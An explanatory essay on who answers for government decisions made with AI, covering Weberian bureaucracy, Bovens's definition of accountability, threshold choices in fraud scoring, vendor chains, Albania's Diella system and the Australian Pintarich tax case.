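# Who decides when government uses AI: perceived machine agency, blame and the right to challenge decisions

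## What does it mean for a government office to make a decision and answer for it?

An administrative decision is a ruling by a public body that settles someone's rights, duties or benefits. Public bodies make many such rulings, on tax returns, visas, disability payments, grants and contracts, and officials have used computers for part of the work for decades. Newer systems estimate risks, draft letters and carry a case through several steps without a person at each one. Scholars of law and public administration therefore ask which person or office made the decision when an agency works this way, who has to explain it, and how the person it affects can get it changed. Deciding and answering for a decision are easiest to understand in a case without AI.

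### One claim, from statute to letter

In an invented case, a woman whose employer has cut her hours applies for a housing allowance, and the agency refuses it five weeks later. Parliament created the allowance by statute, chose to help tenants on low incomes, and left the figures to the minister. The minister then made regulations that set an income ceiling of £1,800 a month and count regular support from relatives as income. Managers at the agency wrote guidance on which documents prove income and how long staff should wait for missing ones. They also decided how many files each caseworker handles in a day.

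The caseworker cannot change the income ceiling, but does decide whether the support the woman gets from her brother is regular. She earns £1,650, and he has sent her £200 in four of the last six months. If that support is regular, her income is £1,850 and she gets nothing; otherwise, she qualifies. The caseworker decides that it is regular, so she is refused. The letter she receives carries the agency's name, a reference to the regulation and the total, but it does not show that the outcome depended on how one official interpreted the word "regular".

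Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among lawful outcomes, and here both readings were lawful. Everyone in the story had some discretion. The minister could make broad choices that applied to all tenants at once, while the caseworker had a narrower choice that settled this tenant's rent.

### Weber's chain of responsibility

In *Bureaucracy* (1921), the German sociologist Max Weber described the kind of office that handles such a claim. Laws or regulations define what the office has authority over, and trained officials have set duties. They apply general rules instead of issuing a new command for each case, and they keep written files. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and people can appeal from a lower office to a higher one under set rules. Weber contrasted this with older forms of rule, in which a king gave a courtier a vague commission for a single task and granted privileges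 as personal favours. In his account, a higher office does not normally take over a lower one's work, so the woman's claim belongs to the caseworker's office unless she appeals.

Responsibility in this structure runs upwards. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber argued that a civil servant may object to an order but, if the superior insists, must carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. A political leader, by contrast, bears personal responsibility for what he does and cannot pass it to anyone else.

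In a parliamentary democracy these duties form a chain, which the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate most of it to ministers, who delegate much of theirs to civil servants and agencies. Civil servants in turn explain their decisions to ministers, ministers to parliament and, at elections, parliament to voters. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson base their account of AI in government on the same chain in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025). They consider an official's power legitimate to the extent that one can trace responsibility for it back to people who answer to the public.

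Weber's model is an ideal type, a deliberately simplified picture. According to *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia article, scholars after the Second World War made it a scapegoat for hierarchy and red tape, partly because they misread it, though the model also drew serious criticism on its merits. Weber himself recognised that ministers do not make every decision taken in their name. He remarked in the 1919 lecture that in routine matters the head of a division had more power than the minister, because the division head understood the technical questions. Long before computers, then, the person formally responsible for a decision could be someone who had not made it, like the minister in the housing case, who has never heard of the woman's brother.

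### Discretion and the public service bargain

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) argued that the decisions and routines of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face, added together, effectively become public policy. He accepted that politicians and senior administrators control a great deal, including benefit levels and categories of eligibility. But rules can widen discretion as well as narrow it. Lipsky observed that in most American public welfare departments the regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic provisions on eligibility and applied the rest selectively. Heavy caseloads also widened discretion, because staff developed shortcuts that their managers had not approved but the office depended on. The caseworker in the housing case may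 have called the brother's payments regular because the other reading meant writing to the brother for a statement, and forty more files were waiting.

Lipsky doubted that better instructions could remove this discretion. Some situations are too complicated for a programmed format. In others the public wants officials to respond to each person with compassion as well as impartiality. Discretion also gives workers self-respect and lets clients believe that the official can help them, which in his view supports the legitimacy of the welfare state. He wrote in 1980 that society was not ready to hand decisions about people to machines, but he also described favouritism and stereotyping among overloaded staff.

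A system that can take in the whole file and all the encyclopedic rules considerably weakens the argument from complexity. Schmitz and Bryson separate that argument from another defence of discretion, which they take from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. On his view, officials differ in moral outlook in ways that correct one another. Some are strict, some are lenient, and a few question instructions or blow the whistle. Better information processing cannot supply this variety, and an agency that uses the same system for every decision may lose it. People disagree about whether the public should want such variety. A more lenient official would have granted the woman her allowance, but reformers who favour uniform rules object to decisions that depend on the official.

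Officials accept limits on their freedom of action in return for certain benefits, an exchange researchers call the public service bargain. The FDA, a British union for civil servants, traces the British version to the Northcote-Trevelyan settlement of 1853. Broadly, civil servants accept restrictions on their political rights and public profile in exchange for a permanent job. Ministers accept merit-based appointment of civil servants and accountability for their departments in exchange for a professional and impartial service that delivers their programme. Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge developed a general theory of such bargains in 2006. As Schmitz and Bryson summarise it, officials give up discretion in exchange for job security and diffused responsibility, which means they carry little or no blame for what they do in their role, provided they follow the rules and remain open to scrutiny.

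That condition matters because, despite the protection, superiors can still question an official internally, hold back a promotion or start disciplinary proceedings. The bargain also fits poorly with Lipsky's findings. It shields officials on the grounds that they carry out other people's choices, but he found them making choices all day. Even the officials it protects have doubts, and the FDA has held a session for members on the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate scheme, about whether the bargain is still fit for purpose.

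### Accountability, transparency and contestability

Politicians use "accountability" for almost anything good in government, but Bovens defined it narrowly enough for an observer to check. An actor, such as an official or an agency, must explain and defend its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an audit office or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and judge what it hears, and the actor may face consequences. An arrangement must meet all of these conditions to count as accountability. A press release does not qualify because no forum can question it, and neither does a consultation before a new policy, because there is no conduct yet to justify.

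Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens included them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes one, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He defined consequences broadly, to include fines, resignations, bad publicity and a forum's power to block or amend the decision. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still hold an office to account if parliament can act on the findings.

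Several forums might review the housing refusal. A court would ask whether the caseworker's reading of "regular" was lawful, an audit office whether the agency pays the right amounts at reasonable cost, and a parliamentary committee whether the rule about relatives is defensible at all. Each would also have to decide who the actor is. The minister, the managers, the caseworker and whoever drafted the regulation all contributed, and some of them may have left their posts. Bovens described the conduct of organisations as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and the difficulty of sorting out individual contributions is known as the problem of many hands.

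A forum can avoid the problem by holding the agency responsible as a body, as courts often do. It can start with the person at the top, such as a minister, and leave staff to answer internally to their superiors. It could in theory hold any member responsible for the whole agency's conduct, which is quick but usually unjust. Or it can judge each official by what they did. Bovens considered this last approach by far the most morally adequate, but it requires evidence of who did what.

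Transparency is the availability of information about how a body works and decides. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. Both support accountability, and people often confuse the three. Bovens warned against equating transparency with accountability, since publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. In the housing case, any one of the three can exist without the others.

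Suppose the agency publishes its guidance and sends the woman her full calculation, but the statute makes its decisions final and no outside body reviews them. She knows exactly why the agency refused her and can do nothing about it, and nobody has to justify the rule. Suppose instead that a parliamentary committee questions the agency's director behind closed doors, condemns the rule and forces the director to resign. That is accountability in full, yet the refusal stands and the woman never learns the reason for it. Or suppose the agency allows every unsuccessful applicant one fresh assessment. A different caseworker opens the file, thinks four payments in six months too few to be regular, and grants the allowance without comment. The woman has contested the decision successfully, but the agency has disclosed nothing and nobody has explained the original refusal. The next applicant with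 a generous brother may well meet the same treatment. (A tribunal that questioned the agency and then overturned the refusal would be a different matter. Bovens would count it as a forum, so contestability and accountability would coincide.)

### Four kinds of system

Systems of very different kinds can now do part of the caseworker's job, and they change different parts of it.

Fixed rules in code are the oldest kind. Programmers turn the regulation into instructions to add up the income, compare the total with £1,800, and pay or refuse. The same entries always give the same result, and anyone who can read the code can follow every step. But the regulation left "regular" undefined, so somebody has to define it for the code, perhaps as three payments in six months, and that definition then applies to every claim in the country. Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on 2002 work by Bovens and Stavros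 Zouridis, describe this as discretion moving from many front-line officials to a few system designers and data analysts.

A predictive score estimates how likely something is, such as a new claim containing an error. Analysts calculate it using a statistical model fitted to past cases. Suppose the woman's claim scores 0.30. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 claims with that score contain an error. The score does not show whether hers is one of them, and it is not a finding about her entitlement. Managers still have to pick a threshold. Her claim would go to an investigator if the threshold were 0.25, but not if it were 0.35. Managers also have to decide what happens when a claim crosses the threshold, such as a phone call or a suspended payment.

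A language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A caseworker might use one to summarise bank statements or draft a refusal. Its prose is just as fluent when it is wrong, and the reason it generates for a refusal may not be one on which anyone based the decision. Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can still verify such output without understanding how the model works internally. If a system marks the points on which two documents disagree, a person can read both and check whether it marked the right ones. This argument is persuasive for short documents, but less so where the agency bought the system so that its staff would not have to read them.

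An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, rather than only giving a single answer. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, give the example of an assistant that could guide people through a housing subsidy application by interpreting what they write, retrieving their data, and completing and submitting the forms. On the agency's side, an agent could fetch the woman's payroll record, find the transfers from her brother, request a statement, suspend the claim when none arrives and send the letter. Caseworkers used to make a choice at each of those steps. Wuttke and colleagues also describe applications that give preliminary decisions in routine cases and pass ambiguous ones to a person. Sorting the cases then becomes a decision too, because if the system classes the brother's payments as routine, no official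 considers what "regular" means.

An agency can combine all of these, for example by using an AI agent that calls a fixed-rule calculator, looks up a risk score and has a language model write the letter. The distinctions still matter because much of the research on blame and human oversight concerns fixed rules and scores, and its results may not hold for AI agents.

### Three senses of agency

Machine agency is the capacity of a system to act and cause effects. The AI agent that suspended the woman's claim had agency in this sense, because its action stopped her money. On this basis, Wuttke and colleagues apply principal-agent theory, which studies how one party delegates work to another that it cannot fully monitor. Classical versions of the theory assume that human agents pursue their own interests and may shirk. Wuttke and colleagues grant that AI systems have no intentions, but biased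 data or a badly specified objective can still make their output depart from what the government wanted, which creates a similar control problem.

Perceived machine agency is the degree to which people see a system as an actor with intentions or judgement of its own. It depends heavily on presentation and need not match what the system does. If the agency signs its fixed-rule program's letter with a first name and says the claim was considered carefully, the woman may imagine somebody weighing her circumstances, although the program only added two figures. If an AI agent made a dozen choices but the letter carries only the agency's letterhead, she may not notice that the agent was involved. Schmitz and Bryson cite evidence that people ascribe moral status to AI systems and that humanlike features have an outsize influence on whether they do. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues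 (2026) cite research suggesting that such features encourage users to treat AI systems as accountable persons.

A moral agent is a being whom others can properly hold responsible for what it does. Schmitz and Bryson connect this status to the penalties that enforce the public service bargain. Officials care about their rank, income and liberty, and nobody can switch those concerns off. Developers can build a system that responds to incentives, but they, an operator or an intruder can just as easily remove that response or delete the system's memory of a penalty. A forum therefore cannot rely on penalties to deter the system. This functional test of moral agency is meant for institutions that work by reward and punishment, and it leaves aside whether a machine could be conscious. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for cases where people mistake a system for a moral agent and so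 fail to notice that no person is answering for the outcome.

Once these senses are separated, some of the language of accountability can still apply to machines. Nguyen and colleagues treat an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose generated reasons auditors can examine, but they state that this is an auditing method and does not make the system culpable. In Bovens's terms, such a system could supply an explanation and even respond to questions about it, but it could not face the consequences. If a court finds that the agency misread "regular", it needs an official or an office to address the judgement to.

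## How can an AI system hide who decided?

A court reviewing the housing refusal could identify who decided, because one caseworker had read the file and judged that the brother's payments were regular. If software had handled the claim, the people who shaped the outcome would have done so months or years before the woman applied. Some of them might have worked for other organisations, and none would have seen her file.

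### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described this change in large Dutch agencies that make thousands of similar decisions. In what it called a street-level bureaucracy, an official handles each case and computers at most store the data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials fill in fixed templates and the software works out most of the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, software processes routine cases from beginning to end. The remaining staff design and maintain the software, manage its output, or deal with questions and objections from the public.

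Officials at the Dutch student grants office originally knew many of the applicants and had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave women less than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. If the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he might conclude that the student needed no grant. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the step before it, so the rules became more detailed as the software spread. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the software produced the decision. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

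A student's car no longer made any difference, but the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts still had to interpret the law to turn it into software. For instance, an administrative court rejected the grants software's interpretation of the rules on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regarded the designers' work as a form of legislation and asked who checked it. Politicians had approved the budgets and the amended regulations, but had never explicitly debated whether they wanted this kind of office. A wrong rule in code can affect hundreds of thousands of people, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

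Code can also have effects that its author never chose. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. The rule may disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave, even though it looks neutral. An auditor could identify who wrote the rule without finding anyone who had decided to exclude mothers.

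Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, returned to the Dutch agencies and found that software settled about 90% of 11 million tax returns a year and, in 2014, 77% of child benefit applications. Both systems applied fixed rules. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building suggested improvements, which managers then approved. Formally nothing had changed, since every new application still needed a decision by a minister or senior manager. But a manager who approves a long series of technical proposals may not notice that one of them changes who receives a fine. Some researchers doubt that discretion moved at all. Jorna and Wagenaar, whose 2007 study Zouridis and colleagues discuss, found that operational staff still had room to interpret the rules, and that IT had only hidden it.

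With a statistical model, someone also has to select the past cases from which the model derives its scores and decide what it should predict. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city that sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra officers record more incidents, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction. A benefits agency can create the same loop by training a fraud model on its old investigations, because those files contain only the fraud that earlier investigators looked for.

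### Who chose the threshold?

Suppose the housing agency receives 100,000 claims in a year, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and investigators examine each claim with a risk score above a threshold. Both columns below use the same statistical model, and only the threshold differs.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds caught | 700 | 500 |
| Frauds missed | 300 | 500 |
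| Honest people investigated | 4,300 | 1,500 |

The lower threshold catches 200 more frauds and puts 2,800 more honest people under investigation, or 14 for each extra fraud. If an investigation costs the agency £150 and stopping a fraud saves £3,000, investigating the extra 3,000 claims costs £450,000 and saves £600,000, so the lower threshold looks worthwhile. But if each of those honest claimants loses £100 because the rent arrives late, the total cost rises by £280,000 to £730,000, and the higher threshold is better. Statistics alone are not enough to choose between the thresholds, because the answer depends on whether anyone counts the claimants' losses. If that judgement appeared in a regulation, the minister might have to defend it in parliament.

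There may be no record of who chose the threshold at which an AI system flags a case for investigation. An analyst may have picked it from a chart, the vendor may have supplied it as a default, or a manager may have set it to match the 2,000 cases a year that the investigation team can handle. The configuration file contains the number and perhaps the date it was last changed, but not the alternatives or the name of the person who weighed them. An agency could easily fix this by keeping a dated, signed note of the alternatives.

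Without such a note, the 4,300 honest people look like the unavoidable errors of a statistical model. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) warn in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that developers can present misclassification as inherent in machine learning, much as programmers have long excused "bugs". Some error is unavoidable here, since even the higher threshold flags 1,500 honest people, but the other 2,800 are investigated because somebody chose the lower one.

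### Ministry, agency, vendor and model provider

The problem of many hands, which Bovens found in ordinary organisations, gets worse when some of the hands are outside government. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem at four levels of computing, which she, Cooper and other colleagues later summarised. No single person in a software company is responsible for every development decision. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules. The finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware can fail. Machine learning adds a sequence of teams that define the task, choose the data, train the model and monitor it in use. They often start from a model that another company has trained, which is itself the work of many hands.

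Suppose the housing agency buys an assistant based on a language model. The ministry wrote the regulation, and the agency set a target of ten days per claim. The vendor instructed the assistant to treat repeated transfers from relatives as regular support. In March the model's developer replaces it with a newer version, and refusals rise. None of the organisations can explain the increase, although each can truthfully describe its own part.

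*Position is Power* (2025) examines one layer of this chain, the system prompt, which gives a language model standing instructions before it receives the user's text. Every organisation in the chain can add its own instructions, often without the others knowing. If the output becomes biased, an organisation cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one, or the combination. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the general result "accountability fragmentation". Companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, or do not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks arise only when components interact, so inspecting a single component would not reveal them. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), contributors may also take responsibility only for the components they directly control and ignore harm elsewhere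 in the chain.

The clearest public example is MyCity, a chatbot New York City launched to advise business owners on local rules, using models from outside companies. As Rystrøm and colleagues recount, the city had not tested it enough on those rules, and it wrongly told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips. It would be hard to establish which data or instructions produced that advice, but much easier to establish that the city released the chatbot to the public.

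Sill (2026) argues in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* that agencies should answer for vendors' systems as well as their own. Under that rule, an affected person would know whom to approach first, but the agency would be no better able to get an explanation from its supplier. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in legal liability remain, especially for model developers. Much therefore depends on the agency's contract with its supplier. Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026) recommend in *Algorithmic Government* that New Zealand's public bodies insist on inspection rights and the ability to move a model to another supplier. An agency that signs a contract without these terms may be unable to answer a court's questions even if it wants to.

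### When a recommendation becomes the decision

By the early 1980s, Dutch grant officers were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but according to Bovens and Zouridis, they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. The paperwork in such an office misidentifies who decided, because it shows the officer who pressed the button and leaves out the designer whose rule produced the proposal.

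Officers can end up approving almost everything a system proposes without any manager ordering it. For example, a screen might show a proposed refusal with the reasons already filled in. An officer who agrees clicks once, while one who disagrees must write a justification and falls behind on the day's quota. After a few months, officers approve almost every proposal, and managers cut the time allowed per case because officers no longer seem to need it. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias, but the workload would push officers toward approval even without it.

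Software can also determine which cases reach an official. Dutch tax officials still use their own judgement on the returns of small and medium-sized businesses, but Zouridis and colleagues report that an algorithm selects which returns they see. An official may examine each of those carefully and still have no influence over the rest. Santoro describes a related mistake he calls the "oversight fallacy", in which an agency holds someone accountable for the visible result when people outside the review had already made the important choices about objectives and data. His article is an opinion piece, but the Dutch selection rules fit his description.

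A result can become even harder to correct once other agencies use it. When the Dutch tax authority settles a return, it also sets the person's official income, which other public bodies use to award means-tested benefits, usually without checking it. Zouridis and colleagues found that agencies relied on citizens to notice errors, and that correcting one was not always easy. In some systems, staff who withdrew a decision could not delete the code it had produced and could only add a note that the code was wrong. Someone who loses a benefit because of a wrong income figure may complain to the benefits office, where staff can truthfully reply that they applied the figure they received.

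### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms. They need different remedies, so it matters which one an agency means when it calls a system a black box.

A vendor may deliberately withhold details of its product as a trade secret, even in court, and an agency may conceal its fraud indicators so that fraudsters cannot avoid them. The agency may have a good reason, but secrecy also spares officials from defending a bad indicator. Systems that governments build themselves can be just as closed, and Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* raises the same concern about them as about purchased models.

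Lack of skill remains a barrier even when an agency publishes everything. The woman in the housing case could download the code and learn nothing from it, and her caseworker might not understand it either. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials at six German agencies, who complained that few staff outside the digital units had digital skills. Training helps, as does an independent expert who can advise a tribunal.

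Some AI systems are too complex for even experts to explain their decisions. A large neural network combines so many numerical values that its calculation does not correspond to any reason a person would give. Experts can change the inputs and observe the effect, but they cannot find a rule by reading the network's values. Simpler statistical models do not have this problem. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses logistic regression, which gives each factor a fixed weight, to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Rystrøm and colleagues note that auditors can inspect those weights and see which factors raise a score.

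The Dutch child benefit and tax systems, which do not fit neatly into Burrell's scheme, show that a government can lose track of its own decisions without any machine learning. The systems only did arithmetic with fixed rules, yet Zouridis and colleagues found that even IT experts could not isolate the rules from the surrounding process. The applications were old, and staff had been adding to them for years.

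All these kinds of opacity conceal how a system reached a result, but who is responsible for using it is a separate question. Even if nobody can explain why a neural network gave one claim a score of 0.31, the agency's papers can still show which director bought the network, who set the threshold, and who decided to suspend payments above it. When an official tells a court that the score is inexplicable, the court can still ask why the agency relied on it.

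### Steps that no person chose

Officials approve an AI agent's process in advance, and the agent then takes many steps that nobody approved individually. In the housing example, the agent suspended the claim because the brother's statement had not arrived. The agency's guidance sets a waiting time for documents from claimants, but not from relatives. The official who approved the agent had seen only an instruction to allow a reasonable time. The agent allowed ten days in this case and fourteen in the next. The woman's brother was abroad for twelve days, so she lost her money. If each of ten steps can go two ways, a claim can take 1,024 routes, and the official probably looked at only a few.

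Rystrøm and colleagues describe this as a shift from single decisions to continuing processes, which makes it harder to attribute an outcome to an individual. They conclude that agencies must be able to monitor an agent and intervene while it is running. The German officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed instead consulted compliance staff at particular moments, such as when a project started or a feature was added, and oversight generally stopped once a system was approved. Few of their organisations had logging requirements specific to AI. Agents also draw on databases from several departments, and the officials already found it difficult to assign responsibility for projects that crossed departmental lines. The sample was only six people, recruited through a training course, who described the oversight of digital projects in general. The researchers themselves inferred that agents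 will strain these arrangements, which is plausible.

Estonia is upgrading a government chatbot called Bürokratt with a language model that can query public databases. Bürokratt is eventually meant to coordinate the AI agents of different public bodies. If one body's agent acted on another's mistaken output, anyone trying to trace the error would need records from both bodies.

Santoro takes the idea further by imagining a city platform that coordinates traffic, energy, policing and budgets. The city authorises an update that lets the platform set its own intermediate objectives. Investment then drifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well, and no official can fully explain how the platform resolved the trade-offs. Even so, somebody at the city decided to authorise the update. That person let the platform weigh one neighbourhood against another without fixing any limits, and could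 be asked to justify doing so.

### When software makes decisions easier to trace

Human decisions can also be hard to trace. The letter in the housing case did not show how the caseworker had read "regular", and a grant officer who disliked a student's car could easily have left that dislike out of the file. Software can record the data it used, the rule it applied and the time of each step, at very little cost. Some scholars therefore expect automation to make government more accountable.

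Bovens and Zouridis took this view seriously. They wrote that the system-level bureaucracy was in one respect the high point of the rule-bound authority Weber described, because it left officials hardly any room for personal bias. They proposed publishing the decision trees so that citizens could check their own cases and designers would have to defend their interpretations. They also cited Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems, programs that apply coded legal rules, fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. On that evidence, partial automation may be the worst arrangement, since the official takes formal responsibility for a result that neither the official nor the software has properly checked.

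Schmitz and Bryson extend the argument to AI, which they think could continue bureaucratic record-keeping. They attribute hidden responsibility to how people design systems and offices. They also concede that digital technology does not guarantee that the necessary records exist or are unaltered, and the untraceable Dutch rules support this point.

The case for software is strongest when a system applies fixed rules and its designers have linked each rule to the provision it implements. Rystrøm and colleagues report that benefits platforms in Florida, Texas and California typically failed because rules were coded wrongly or the software distorted policy. With good documentation, a reviewer can find such an error by comparing the code with the regulation.

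Other systems need fuller records. For a predictive score, the agency must keep the model version, the claimant's data and the threshold in force at the time. For a language model, it must keep every prompt in the chain, including any that the vendor or developer added and may refuse to disclose. For an agent, it must keep each action the agent took and the permission it acted under. Cooper and colleagues see tracing harm through reused models as a technical challenge that engineers can address. But a provider may own some of the records, and Schmitz and Bryson point out that a provider can go bankrupt or drop the product.

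Even a complete log may not show who made a decision. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide for American state and local agencies, rightly treats an accessible audit trail and human oversight and ownership as separate principles. A log entry might give the woman's score as 0.31 and the threshold as 0.25, and record that the system suspended her payments at 09:14. A court would need a signed note to learn who chose 0.25 and whether they knew how many honest people it would catch, and the agency may never have written one.

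## Can a machine make a government decision in law?

Even when nobody can show who chose an outcome, a court has to settle whether the agency made a decision and in whose name. Albania raised this question publicly in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and oversee bidding for government contracts.

### Albania's AI minister

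Diella began as a virtual assistant. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft and put it on the government's online services portal in January 2025. By September it had helped people with about a million digital inquiries and documents, according to Fortune (2025). Rama then promised that it would make tenders entirely free of corruption, which has long hindered Albania's efforts to join the EU.

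President Bajram Begaj never appointed Diella to the cabinet. On 12 September he decreed Rama's appointment as prime minister. Article 2 of that decree, quoted in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "Ministry of Artificial Intelligence". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) cited it as Article 3, but the Presidency referred to Article 2 in a statement printed in Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*. Begaj's later decree named 16 ministers, all of them people. CP24 (2025) reported that when Begaj was asked whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he did not go as far as calling Diella's role a ministerial post.

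The Albanian Government lists the virtual ministry among Rama's own duties, and the decree names him. *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a note by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, gives Diella the formal title of Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. However, it cites a page on the prime minister's website, which is weaker evidence of who holds the power than the decree.

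In practice, Diella has answered questions and helped people apply for documents. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, summarising a New York Times report of January 2026, also described help with online services and said assessing bids was a future task. Koha also says the German Council on Foreign Relations found that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with the government's timetable. In September 2026, the economy minister was still aiming to bring AI into public procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

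Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the agency that built the system. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. By August 2026 they had charged the director and deputy director but had not indicted either, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, but the case matters because whoever runs a procurement system can influence who wins. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the research group AlgorithmWatch, warned in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that someone could alter the code or the training data to favour a bidder and leave no trace. The public would then believe that Diella had picked the winner when an official had.

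On 10 November 2026 Rama said in Paris that Albania was aiming for procurement entirely by AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. A week later his government presented a centralised procurement model in which decision-making "will remain human". In his speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said work on the new electronic system was ready to start. Diella would gather information on each business from more than 40 public registers and oversee the technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids.

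Diella could affect the result considerably through those tasks. A specification can rule out every firm but one before any official compares the bids. McCarthy Tétrault describes a plan for a procurement expert to review each of Diella's recommendations. But if the experts approve nearly everything, they will be making the decisions only in the sense that Dutch officers decided student grants by pressing a button.

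For now, the law is clearer than the publicity about who is responsible for Diella. Rama is responsible, and AKSHI is an office under his authority, as Tirana Times notes. Yet a video of the avatar introduced the November model, and 24 Orë called the avatar a minister in its headline, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. When Rama first announced the system, one Facebook user predicted that "the stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella". Experiments on human-like AI can help to assess that prediction.

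### Could an AI system hold public office?

DW reports that Article 100 of Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, or human being. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a company. Parliament could in principle make an AI system a legal person and amend the constitution to let it serve on the Council.

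In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be liable for damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a person.

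The best argument for personhood comes from company law. People can sue a company without identifying which employee was at fault, and the company pays from its own assets. But the woman in the housing case can already sue the agency without identifying the caseworker. If she sued the agency's software instead, the defendant would have no money and no power to grant the allowance unless the state supplied both. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that the actor Anila Bisha sued the government over the use of her face and voice for Diella.

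English law already treats some ministerial posts as legal persons, so contracts and duties pass from one minister to the next. The post needs no body, but a human always holds it, and Parliament can question that person and the prime minister can dismiss them. Schmitz and Bryson's argument about penalties implies that the threat of dismissal would not reliably restrain software.

Would-be AI politicians have so far depended on a human candidate. Kayser-Bril describes Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and claimed to have put AI directly on the ballot. The claim was false because Miller himself was the candidate. He won 327 of about 11,500 votes.

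### A tax letter with no decision behind it

Software can change someone's rights without holding any office, and most legal disputes are about simpler systems than Diella. One such dispute began with a letter template at the Australian Taxation Office. In November 2014 a taxpayer named Pintarich owed A$1,156,787.72, including a late payment charge of about A$335,000, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision?* (2018). He asked the office to waive the charge. A tax officer entered information into a computer-based template, and the system generated a letter dated 8 December, according to Sladen Legal's *Decisions, decisions, decisions*.

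According to the letter, the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest charge, if Pintarich paid by 30 January 2015. He paid it. The tax office later told him that he still owed interest, because the letter had gone out in error and nobody had decided to waive the charge.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether the tax office's letter to Pintarich was itself a decision. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), they accepted that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, including the interest. But the officer had not reached that conclusion, so they found no decision and dismissed the appeal.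 Although Pintarich had paid the amount the letter requested, he remained liable for any interest the office did not later waive.

Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies automated their work, since software could now produce a complex decision without any human mental process. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown something they had issued in the form of a decision because they had privately thought something different.

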